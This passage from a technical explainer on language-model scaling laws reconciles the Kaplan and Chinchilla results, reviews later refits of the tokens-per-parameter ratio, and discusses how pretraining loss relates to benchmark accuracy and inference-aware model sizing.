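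The remaining 31 percent comes from tuning the optimiser. With half a million tokens per batch, the smallest models got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimiser's smoothing settings separately for each model size. The shares are rough, because they depend on the order of the corrections and on the dataset. On OpenWebText2, for example, they are 48, 28 and 25 percent.

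Hoffmann's team had instead suspected that Kaplan's learning rates did not decay in time for the end of each run. After correcting the warmup, Porian's team matched the decay to each run's length, which moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. Their tuned experiment reached 0.497 without any decay. Decay has little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens, though it does improve the loss, and by more at larger budgets.

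Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a simpler explanation, attributing nearly all of the discrepancy to how parameters are counted. They used the Chinchilla law to calculate the exponent a team would have measured with models of Kaplan's sizes if it ignored the embeddings. They got 0.74 with Hoffmann's original coefficients and 0.78 with the corrected ones. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its embedding parameters grow with the width and the rest grow with the cube of the width. The two parts are equal at around 10 million non-embedding parameters. Near that size the scaling relationship bends, so a straight line fitted there has the wrong slope. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

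The two accounts disagree about how much the counting matters, mostly because they explain different exponents. Porian's team set out to explain Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song set out to explain the published 0.73, which already includes a correction for oversized batches. The models Pearce and Song trained were also tiny, and embeddings matter most at that size. The disagreement doesn't affect the rule, since both teams end up near Hoffmann's exponent of 0.5, Pearce and Song by counting the embeddings and Porian's team after all three corrections.

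### Later tests on the same runs

The parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper are ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the size of all 50 models listed in the paper from their widths and depths. The standard formula's results differed from the printed counts for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at worst. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four matched the printed counts for 44 of the 50. The team then refitted the law with all three sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. It was steadier with the standard formula's counts, falling by 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the printed counts.

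They also deliberately corrupted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the recommended ratio but leaves it constant across budgets. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model is worse, because it changes small models' counts by a larger fraction. Additions and subtractions of up to 40 million, about the size of the smallest model, gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly this kind of error. These tests only cover mistakes in N, since they still use Hoffmann's losses and form of the law.

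Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the form of the Chinchilla formula isn't quite right. Using Besiroglu's 240 reconstructed runs, they repeatedly held back a fifth of the data and predicted its losses from the rest. A small neural network and a kernel regression, which predicts each loss from similar runs, both had mean squared errors little more than half the Chinchilla formula's. When they fitted the effect of data separately for each model size, the exponents mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, so the formula's single β is roughly an average across model sizes.

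Yet the best split of compute between model size and data is nearly the same under both fits. The exponent for model size is 0.482 with the neural network and 0.513 with the formula, so the formula gets the location of the minimum about right even though it describes the loss imperfectly. There is also no particular reason to expect a neural network fitted to small runs to predict well at a hundred times their scale, so the formula may still be the better choice for extrapolation.

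The largest challenge to the number 20 comes from Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue on theoretical grounds that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that only the coefficients depend on the data and architecture. Their law has one term for the number of tokens, one for the model's width m and one for its depth ℓ (the number of layers):

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀.

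At the best shape, the width and depth terms combine into c_N/N^(1/3). The exponents for parameters and tokens are then equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (c_D/c_N)³ at every compute budget. Fitting 235 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs gives c_D = 1,084 and c_N = 327, for a ratio of 36.4 ± 2.1.

But the same paper also fits the same runs with model size as a single variable, which gives a c_D of 1,076 and a c_N of 374. Cubing c_D/c_N gives about 24 tokens per parameter. A 14 percent change in one coefficient cuts the answer by a third because the formula cubes it. The two fits probably differ because the version with width and depth assumes an ideal shape, which the real models only approximate, and counts parameters as 12 × m² × ℓ, without embeddings. The quoted error of 2.1 covers the scatter in the data but not this choice between fits. Liu and Gore also report 21.3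 ± 0.5 tokens per parameter for the Farseer model family and 60 ± 38 for Pythia. They suspect that Pythia's large, constant batch size raised its figure.

The next table shows how much compute a developer would waste by following each recommendation for Gopher's budget, assuming that the corrected Chinchilla law is true. The last column is the share of the compute that a run with the best split would have saved while reaching the same loss.

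| Recommendation | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 480 billion | 0.4 | 70% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 18 | none |
| Liu and Gore, single size variable | 64 billion | 24 | under 1% |
| Liu and Gore, width and depth | 51 billion | 36 | 4% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original parametric fit | 40 billion | 60 | 12% |

Whether the best ratio is 18 or 36 tokens per parameter is scientifically interesting, but the choice affects the compute budget by only 4 percent. Following Kaplan's advice would have been much worse.

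### Experiments that cannot test the rule

Many later studies have trained all their models at one ratio, often 20, and then fitted a scaling law to the results. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why this fails. Put D = 20N into the Chinchilla law and, for simplicity, let the two exponents be equal:

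L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α.

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. A large A with a small B fits as well as the reverse, and the two imply very different best ratios. If the exponents differ slightly, A and B can be separated in principle, but tiny errors in the measured losses produce huge errors in the coefficients. Researchers who train every model at 20 tokens per parameter therefore can't tell whether 20 is the best ratio.

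Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters across runs fixes this problem. Kricheli and colleagues derive a test that a team can apply before training, using only the planned ratios and a rough value for β. With β = 0.28 and their standard threshold, an experiment passes if half its runs use 5 tokens per parameter and half use 80, but fails if the halves use 10 and 40. Of the 24 published designs they tested, 11 passed, including Hoffmann's, which passed comfortably with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the others failed narrowly, which the researchers take to mean that the split between model size and data is poorly determined, not that the fit is useless.

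In their own experiments on about 1,900 small models, designs with freely varied sizes and token counts predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 percent of comparisons than designs restricted to twelve fixed ratios. The models had 5 to 77 million parameters and shared one architecture, so that percentage may not carry over to large models, although the algebra doesn't depend on scale.

The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, reported in 2024 that far more than 20 tokens per parameter was best, and attributed this to improvements in model design since Chinchilla. Porian's team used most of the same improvements and still got a result close to Hoffmann's. MiniCPM's runs covered only six ratios of tokens to parameters, between 10 and 60, and Kricheli's team lists that design among the failures. MiniCPM's higher figure seems more likely to come from a weak experiment than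 from a change in the optimum, but this isn't proven.

A fit can pass the test and still have imprecise coefficients. In Besiroglu's refit of Hoffmann's well-spread runs, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

The IsoFLOP method has its own design problem, and the shape of the loss curve explains little of its error for Llama 3. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3's nearly symmetric loss surface, with model sizes that drifted increasingly off-centre, fitting parabolas wasted only 0.2 percent of the compute, compared with 6.5 percent on the real data. The error came from particular curves, some with their lowest point too far from the middle of the tested sizes and some too flat to have a clear lowest point. Once the team removed these curves, the two methods nearly agreed.

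They did the same with the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, where filtering cut the waste from 38 percent of the budget to 12.5 percent. That is a larger disagreement than Hoffmann's published figures suggest. It is also a reason to be careful about using the agreement between the three methods to support the rule, since that agreement depends partly on which runs go into the fit.

### Data quality

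Everything so far assumes fresh web text and a dense model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in its 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM that better text shifts the optimum towards larger models and fewer tokens. Its main evidence was a comparison of datasets. On OpenWebText2, which the company considered its best, the optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.578. With that exponent, the best number of tokens per parameter would fall by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

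Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through the text more than once, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens. If so, the shift would come from repetition rather than quality. They didn't rerun DeepSeek's experiment, so this is a conjecture, but the exponent differs by just 0.02 between their own two datasets and by 0.03 between Hoffmann's web pages and code.

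Barkeshli's team has the clearest evidence that the type of training data can shift the optimum. They trained small models on artificial text of increasing realism. In the simplest text, each token depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real text. More realistic text came from language models with one or two layers. The parameter exponent α was 0.98 on the simplest text, 0.55 on the output of a one-layer model and about 0.5 on natural text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. On the simplest text, extra parameters soon stopped helping, and the best model size grew much more slowly than the number of tokens.

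This counts against Liu and Gore's expectation that the exponents stay fixed. They could reply that their theory doesn't cover such simple text, because their argument needs fairly confident predictions and this text leaves the next token very uncertain. For ordinary web text, the two papers' predictions are hard to tell apart. The ratio will probably be different for a developer training on protein sequences or the logs of a single machine.

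The training recipe also matters. Barkeshli's experiments with artificial text used maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts initial values and learning rates as models get wider. With this recipe, natural text gave exponents of 0.42 for parameters and 0.58 for tokens, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters would rise by about 45 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The team calls the result preliminary, and its models had only two or four layers and processed 50 tokens at a time. The larger experiments found nothing comparable, but few of them tested it.

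### Repeated data

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend the Chinchilla law to repeated data. In their law D is the amount of unique data, T is the total processed including repeats, and the loss depends on

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

The first two terms are penalties for a small model and for short training, much as before. The third is a penalty for overfitting, which grows when a large model has little unique text. The loss itself is

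L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h),

so it can never exceed L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 32,000 that is ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 nats. When h is small and every token is new, the law behaves much like Chinchilla's. Bryant and Liu tested it on nine sets of runs, five of them from published language-model studies, by predicting the runs with the most compute or the most data from the others. It beat five rival formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons.

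They then add a price for data. If data is free, the best plan is the same as Hoffmann's. As data becomes more expensive, the best plan is to make more passes over a smaller collection. The ratio of tokens to parameters is then ambiguous, because T/N and D/N can differ widely.

The overfitting penalty depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, more passes over the text eventually made the loss worse. Adding parameters did too, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. The team then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual 0.1. With that change, the loss kept falling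 as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, or one unique token for every seven parameters.

That model is 140 times too big for its data by the 20-to-1 rule. It made eight passes over the text. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 330 million parameters on 6.7 billion fresh tokens. Kim's team was deliberately studying what to do when text is scarce, as it is for a developer with a small specialised collection and plenty of chips. Hoffmann had asked how to spend limited compute when text is plentiful. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models helped even more. The team extrapolates that combining this averaging with larger models and stronger weight decay would match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. Their experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, so the benefit for a frontier model is a guess.

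### Mixture-of-experts models

It isn't clear how to apthe rule to mixture-of-experts models, because "parameters" could mean active or total parameters. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, twenty tokens per active parameter would be 2.1 trillion tokens, and twenty per total parameter would be 56 trillion. Using the active count in 6ND gives the right compute, but that count may not be the right one for predicting loss, because the experts that are inactive on one token store information that the model uses on others.

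There is little evidence on whether the rule holds for mixture-of-experts models, so applying "20 tokens per parameter" to them is a guess. Czech and colleagues include one published law for a mixture-of-experts model that processes both text and images, in which β is 1.91 times α. The exponent for model size is then 1.91/2.91 = 0.66, so the best number of tokens per parameter would roughly halve with each tenfold increase in compute. The model differs from Chinchilla in both architecture and data, so we can't tell from this law which of them is responsible. Liu and Gore predict that adding experts should change the coefficients, especially the one for depth, but not the exponents. They haven't tested this.

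### What to re-estimate for a new setup

A developer with a new architecture, dataset or training recipe should measure the following again, roughly in this order.

1. **The parameter and compute counts.** Include the embeddings and the last layer, which matter most in the small test models. For a mixture-of-experts model, record active and total parameters separately and keep the number of experts and the share in use fixed across the test models, or treat them as further variables.
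2. **The optimiser settings at each size.** Badly tuned small models tilt the whole line, as they did for Kaplan's team. Porian and colleagues spent 2 × 10^20 FLOPs on tuning and concluded afterwards that models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, at about a fourteenth of the cost.
3. **The best size at several budgets.** Train models on both sides of the expected optimum, with widely spread ratios, and move the range of sizes if the lowest loss falls near its edge.
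4. **The loss law.** Fit all five coefficients directly as well as using parabolas, and refit to resampled data to see how far the answer moves. A large gap between the two methods usually means something is wrong with the runs.
5. **The effect of repetition,** if the full run will go through any large part of its data more than once. The test runs need to repeat data to a similar degree, with weight decay tuned for it.

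As a final check, Porian's team trained a 901-million-parameter model at the predicted optimum, using about three times the largest compute budget in their main experiment. Its loss matched the predicted curve.

None of this takes much compute next to a large training run. One full set of Porian's experiments took 1.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than a three-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute. Whether it is worth doing depends on how wrong the ratio might be. Under the corrected law, a ratio that is too high or too low by a factor of two wastes about 4 percent of the compute, and a factor of four wastes about 16 percent. For a dense model on fresh web text, 20 is probably within a factor of two, and a team with a small budget can use it. Heavy repetition, unusual data or a mixture of experts could each push the error well past a factor of two.

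## Whether lower training loss means better task performance

The 20-to-1 rule minimises pretraining loss, but people train models to do tasks such as answering questions, writing code or grading other models' work. Because Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute to train, Hoffmann and colleagues could compare them to check whether a lower loss helped with such tasks. They ran both models on a range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers.

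### Chinchilla against Gopher

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent, while guessing would get 25 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Those four results are weak evidence, because the gaps were five points or less and both models scored below 45 percent in each subject. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of puzzles and language problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent, and Chinchilla did worse on only four tasks.

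The size of the gain varied a lot from one benchmark to the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gopher | Chinchilla | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no examples given | Trivia from memory | 52.8% | 67.0% | 14.2 |
| TruthfulQA, no examples given | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 29.5% | 43.6% | 14.1 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% | 10.7 |
| BIG-bench, 62 tasks | Mixed | 54.4% | 65.1% | 10.7 |
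| MMLU | Exam questions | 60.0% | 67.6% | 7.6 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.1% | 74.9% | 4.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 79.2% | 80.8% | 1.6 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0.0 |

Every row compares the same two models, so the difference in pretraining loss is the same throughout, yet the gains range from zero to 14 points. The same reduction in loss can therefore produce different gains in accuracy on different tasks. Toxicity didn't improve at all. Hoffmann's team generated 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher.

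Chinchilla had advantages besides its size and extra text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, switching to AdamW and higher precision alone clearly improved the loss. Hoffmann's team reported that the new tokeniser helped with mathematics and chemistry. The data mix also had slightly more books and less Wikipedia.

Leakage is another possible confound. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include test material. Hoffmann's team worried about this mainly for benchmarks that measure next-token prediction, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. The gains are broad enough that the better split of compute probably accounts for most of them, but the experiment can't separate the causes because each model was trained only once.

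### How a small loss gap can become a large score gap

The corrected Chinchilla law from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a predicted loss for each model. The three terms are the irreducible loss, the parameter penalty and the data penalty:

- Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996
- Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Chinchilla's loss is 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's. If Gopher gave the right token a probability of 50 percent, an improvement of that size would raise it to 51.3 percent. On MMLU, Chinchilla answered 32.4 percent of questions incorrectly, almost a fifth less than Gopher's 40.0 percent.

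Part of the mismatch arises because most of the two nats of loss is irreducible. The 0.026-nat difference is 14 percent of Gopher's reducible loss. Under the same law, a developer who always splits compute optimally between model size and training data would need about 2.3 times as much compute to reach Chinchilla's loss as to reach Gopher's.

The real gap was also probably larger than the law predicts. Hoffmann's team measured both models on the Pile, a public collection of text, in bits per byte. This measures loss per byte of text instead of per token, which allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenisers. On the Pile's web pages, Chinchilla's loss was 3.5 percent lower than Gopher's (0.667 against 0.691), while the corrected law predicts 1.3 percent. The better optimiser, leakage, or an error in the law when applied so far from its data could each explain the difference.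 Even so, a 3.5 percent reduction in a loss of two nats is only 0.07 nats.

The gap also depended on the type of text. It was 0.018 bits per byte on descriptions of medical research grants and six times as large, 0.108, on old books from Project Gutenberg.

A small drop in average loss can also come from large improvements on a few tokens. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy for both models, such as the "of" in "because of the rain". If the whole improvement of 0.026 nats came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would fall by 2.6 nats each, and their probability would rise about thirteenfold. If they were names, dates and technical terms, the model would do far better at trivia.

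Then there is the scoring. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a multiple-choice score comes out of a model's probabilities:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written next. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
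2. Turn it back into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options add up to one.
4. Score the question 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't.

The last two steps depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure. Schaeffer's team give the example of a four-option question where the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right. If one of them has more than 0.4, the model gets it wrong, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same.

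The final step is also a threshold. If a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the correct option and 0.41 to a wrong one, and a slightly better model reverses those probabilities, the loss on the correct answer falls by ln(0.41/0.40), or 0.025 nats, while the score rises from 0 to 1. A small improvement in loss could therefore flip many answers on a benchmark with many such near-ties, but it would flip almost none on a benchmark where one option is far ahead on nearly every question.

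Schaeffer's team tested the effect of each step using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the model's score correlated with training compute. Their example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With log-probabilities, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40 percent did. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further, and the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, didn't restore them.

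Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this either. Larger models tended to put more probability on both the correct and the wrong options, presumably because they had learned what a plausible answer looks like. For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

This makes the Chinchilla result unsurprising but doesn't fully explain it. A full explanation would require both models' probabilities for every option on every question.

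### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Developers would like to know a large model's benchmark scores before they pay to train it. Because loss is easier to predict than accuracy, a common method is to forecast the loss first and then convert it. In the version that *Signal and Noise* (2025) sets out, the first step is a law of the same form as Chinchilla's, fitted to the loss L on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions instead of on general text. The second step turns that loss into an accuracy:

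accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Accuracy starts near a floor b, which is the score from guessing, and levels off at a + b. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is. (k is negative, since accuracy rises as loss falls.)

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* that Meta used a sigmoid like this to estimate accuracies for Llama 3. The invented example below applies the sigmoid to a four-option benchmark, with a = 0.70, b = 0.25, L₀ = 1.0 and k = −10.

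| Loss on correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 28% |
| 1.2 | 33% |
| 1.1 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 92% |

The loss in each row is 0.1 nats lower than in the row before. Lowering the loss from 1.3 to 1.2 raises accuracy by 5 points, while lowering it from 1.1 to 1.0 raises accuracy by 16. A developer whose small models all have losses above 1.3 sees only accuracies between 25 and 28 percent, which make it very hard to tell at what loss accuracy starts to rise steeply.

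The steep part of the sigmoid is also a problem, because small errors in the loss forecast cause large errors in predicted accuracy. At a loss of 1.0 in this example, an error of 0.03 nats moves the predicted accuracy by about 5 points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used a two-step forecast as a baseline and ran into both problems. The sigmoid could not be fitted to small models, because their accuracies were near zero. It fitted well with measured accuracies from more capable models, but the loss forecast became inaccurate once enough of the larger models were held out, and small errors in loss became large errors in accuracy. The error would hardly matter here if the loss forecast were as good as the one for Marin's Delphi models, which was within 0.2 percent, but few forecasts are that good.

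Some evidence suggests that developers can predict task accuracy without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, using runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. Its predictions for larger models were off by less than 3 percentage points on average. Those models had at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and the fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The method therefore works for modest increases in scale once accuracy on a task has started to improve, but it can't predict when accuracy near chance will start to improve.

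### How often the trend is clean

Success on a few chosen benchmarks doesn't show how common success is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for the simplest useful pattern, in which accuracy follows a straight line once the loss has gone through a fixed exponential transformation. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted closely. The other 28 failed in one of these ways:

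- **Inverse:** models with lower loss did worse.
- **Nonmonotonic:** performance went up and then down, or the reverse.
- **Noisy:** performance improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** performance showed no visible relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** performance stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. Gadre's team had trained some models on the web pages in C4 and others on RedPajama, a broader mix. When Lourie's team measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, which tests question answering in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. Both comparisons used the same models and CoQA scores.

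Magnusson and colleagues also tested ten of these tasks, and three behaved differently in their study. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's, possibly because Gadre's version had fewer answer options. MMLU improved as loss fell in both studies, but the trends differed in noise and shape. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, improved in Gadre's study but showed no trend in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

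The BoolQ case is a reason not to read too much into the 39 percent. Some of the failures come from the experiments rather than the tasks, and a few tasks would probably pass if a wider range of models were tested. A breakthrough task might also follow a sigmoid that a straight-line test can't detect. The figure is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from a handful of small models, but it doesn't mean that loss is irrelevant to the other 61 percent of tasks.

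### When the training data is the same

Loss is a much better guide when the models being compared learned from the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points for a given training setup fell along a curve:

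task loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the general text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted parameters. The team then changed one part of the setup at a time to see whether the curve moved. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference. The tokeniser and the architecture had minor effects, even when the team replaced a Llama-style transformer with Mamba, a quite different design. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way.

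Two of their Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, had the same average loss of 3.58 nats on five collections of general text. One was trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. On five benchmarks, however, the C4 model's average loss was 4.78 and the FineWeb-Edu model's was 4.04. Most of that difference came from MMLU, where the losses were 5.33 and 2.24. Two Mamba models trained on the same datasets showed a similar pattern.

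This is strong evidence about loss on correct answers, but not about accuracy. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC Challenge, even though its loss followed its curve smoothly. The team's own models were also small, at around 420 million parameters, though the study included larger models from other developers.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, go further and say that loss fully captures capability as long as the data stays fixed. They mostly assume this, citing Mayilvahanan's results, but they also ran one small check, using models of up to 134 million parameters. They trained transformers with two different placements of the normalisation layers, which keep a model's internal numbers in a manageable range, and compared accuracy with loss on several easy benchmarks. Both designs showed the same relationship between accuracy and loss.

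Nicholas Lourie is the first author of both this paper and the one with the 39 percent figure. The two papers' claims are compatible, since models with equal loss can get equal scores even if scores often don't rise along a simple line as loss falls. For example, two models with the same loss might both be guessing on a hard task, while a model with somewhat lower loss might solve it. A researcher choosing between two designs on the same data can pick the one with the lower loss without knowing what score it will reach, but someone who needs to know the score still has the problem of forecasting it.

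Chinchilla and Gopher are close to the favourable case because they drew on the same text collection in slightly different proportions, but most comparisons between finished models are not. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models that differed only in the proportions of text taken from each source. At equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-bench. The team also compared open models from several developers, measuring loss per character to allow for their different tokenisers. Models with the same loss on text from MMLU or BBH could have quite different scores on those benchmarks.

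Their remedy is to learn a weight for each token in a set of 550 examples instead of counting all tokens equally. They fit the weights so that a sigmoid function of the weighted loss predicts benchmark scores. Across six benchmarks, the typical error was about three percentage points. This supports the idea that a minority of tokens carries most of the information about a skill. But the examples come largely from the benchmarks themselves and the weights are fitted to known scores, so the method can't replace benchmark results until many have been collected.

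### Different skills have different best sizes

If some text matters more than other text for a given skill, the best split of compute might depend on the skill. Roberts and colleagues tested this with IsoFLOP curves, using nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions, some about factual knowledge and some about code, rather than on general text.

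The best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens than Meta's published scaling law for Llama 3 recommends, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more tokens.

The training data had far more factual text (58 percent) than code (20 percent), which could explain the difference, so Roberts's team trained further models with different proportions. Raising the share of code made the best model for code larger, so the data explains part of the difference. But the best model for factual questions was still larger than the best model for code when each skill had the same share of the data. The two best sizes matched only when the data had about 2.1 times as much code as factual text. The team suspect that the remaining difference arises because facts are harder to compress. A model can reuse the rules of a programming language, but it has to store each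 composer's birthplace separately.

The finding affects the 20-to-1 rule because the best model size depends partly on the validation text, the held-out text on which developers measure loss. Roberts's team tried two collections of web pages and one of code. At the smallest budget, the best model size differed by over 30 percent depending on which collection they used. At the three largest budgets, it differed by less, but still by over 10 percent.

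These corrections are modest. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, making a model 30 percent too large wastes less than 4 percent of the compute. The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla was far larger than that. Gopher was four times Chinchilla's size, and Chinchilla still beat it by 14 points on trivia, even though extra parameters particularly help with factual knowledge. Roberts's team point out that the effect of a wrongly sized model on accuracy might be larger than its effect on loss. If accuracy is on the steep part of a sigmoid, a small increase in loss could produce a larger drop in test scores. They leave that question open.

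The study has other limits. Its largest compute budget is about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's, and the experiments with different data proportions used only the smallest budget. The study also uses code to represent reasoning in general, because the team wanted to avoid defining reasoning. The result for code may not apply to other reasoning tasks, such as checking legal arguments.

### Judging as a downstream task

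Grading answers is a downstream task, so all of these complications apply to it. None of the studies above measured grading, so what follows is an inference from how other tasks behave.

How much a judge gains from lower loss depends heavily on what it has to grade. A judge that has to output "A" or "B" picks the option with the higher probability, so raising the better reply's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong verdict into a right one. A lower loss can change the verdict only when the two replies are close. Almost any recent model can reject the claim that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, so a better-trained judge would gain nothing on pairs with errors that obvious. On a set of proofs with one subtle error each, a small improvement in loss might change many verdicts.

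Judges also go through post-training, which can change a model a great deal while its original pretraining loss stays the same. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) during reinforcement learning with a sigmoid in the logarithm of the compute spent on that stage. The curve has a ceiling, a steepness and a midpoint where half of the total gain has been reached. Pretraining loss instead follows a power law, falling slowly towards its irreducible value. A better base presumably helps, but two judges whose bases have the same pretraining loss could still finish with different abilities, because one had more reinforcement learning or a recipe with a higher ceiling.

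The results on skills suggest that a judge of factual answers might benefit more from extra parameters than a judge of code would. That is a poor basis for choosing an existing model, because the best sizes in Roberts's experiments differed by only tens of percent, while the available open models often differ severalfold in size, as well as in training data and post-training.

Pretraining loss is most useful for choosing an evaluator's base model from a single family. If the candidates learned from the same data and will go through the same fine-tuning, the one with the lowest loss is a sensible first guess. That guess is unsafe when the models come from different companies. The two Llama models with a loss of 3.58 had the same architecture and number of parameters, but one was far worse at predicting the answers to exam questions.

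## Choosing model size when the model will be used many times

Hoffmann's calculation leaves out the cost of running the finished model, which a developer who expects heavy use should include.

If a model will process T tokens after training, its lifetime compute is

6ND + 2NT.

Inference compute equals training compute when T = 3D, which is 4.2 trillion tokens for Chinchilla, and successful products reach that volume. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens per day. At 10 billion a day, Chinchilla would reach 4.2 trillion in 14 months.

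Evaluation work is nowhere near this scale. If a researcher runs a judge of Chinchilla's size on a million cases, at 3,000 tokens each, the run processes 3 billion tokens and takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.07 percent of Chinchilla's training compute. Matching the training compute would take 1,400 such runs. A developer who trained a model for a single evaluation run could ignore the compute needed to run it.

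### A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size

If DeepMind had spent Chinchilla's training compute on a model with 17.5 billion parameters, it could have trained the model on 5.6 trillion tokens, or 320 per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.8172 + 0.1320 + 0.0453 = 1.9945 nats.

The smaller model's predicted loss is about 0.02 nats above Chinchilla's 1.9739, but the model takes a quarter of the compute to run per token. Its predicted loss is also slightly lower than Gopher's 1.9996, with a sixteenth of Gopher's parameters.

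This is overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size, usually to get a model that takes less compute to run. It wastes training compute, since a run with the best split between model size and tokens could have reached the same loss of 1.9945 with about half the budget.

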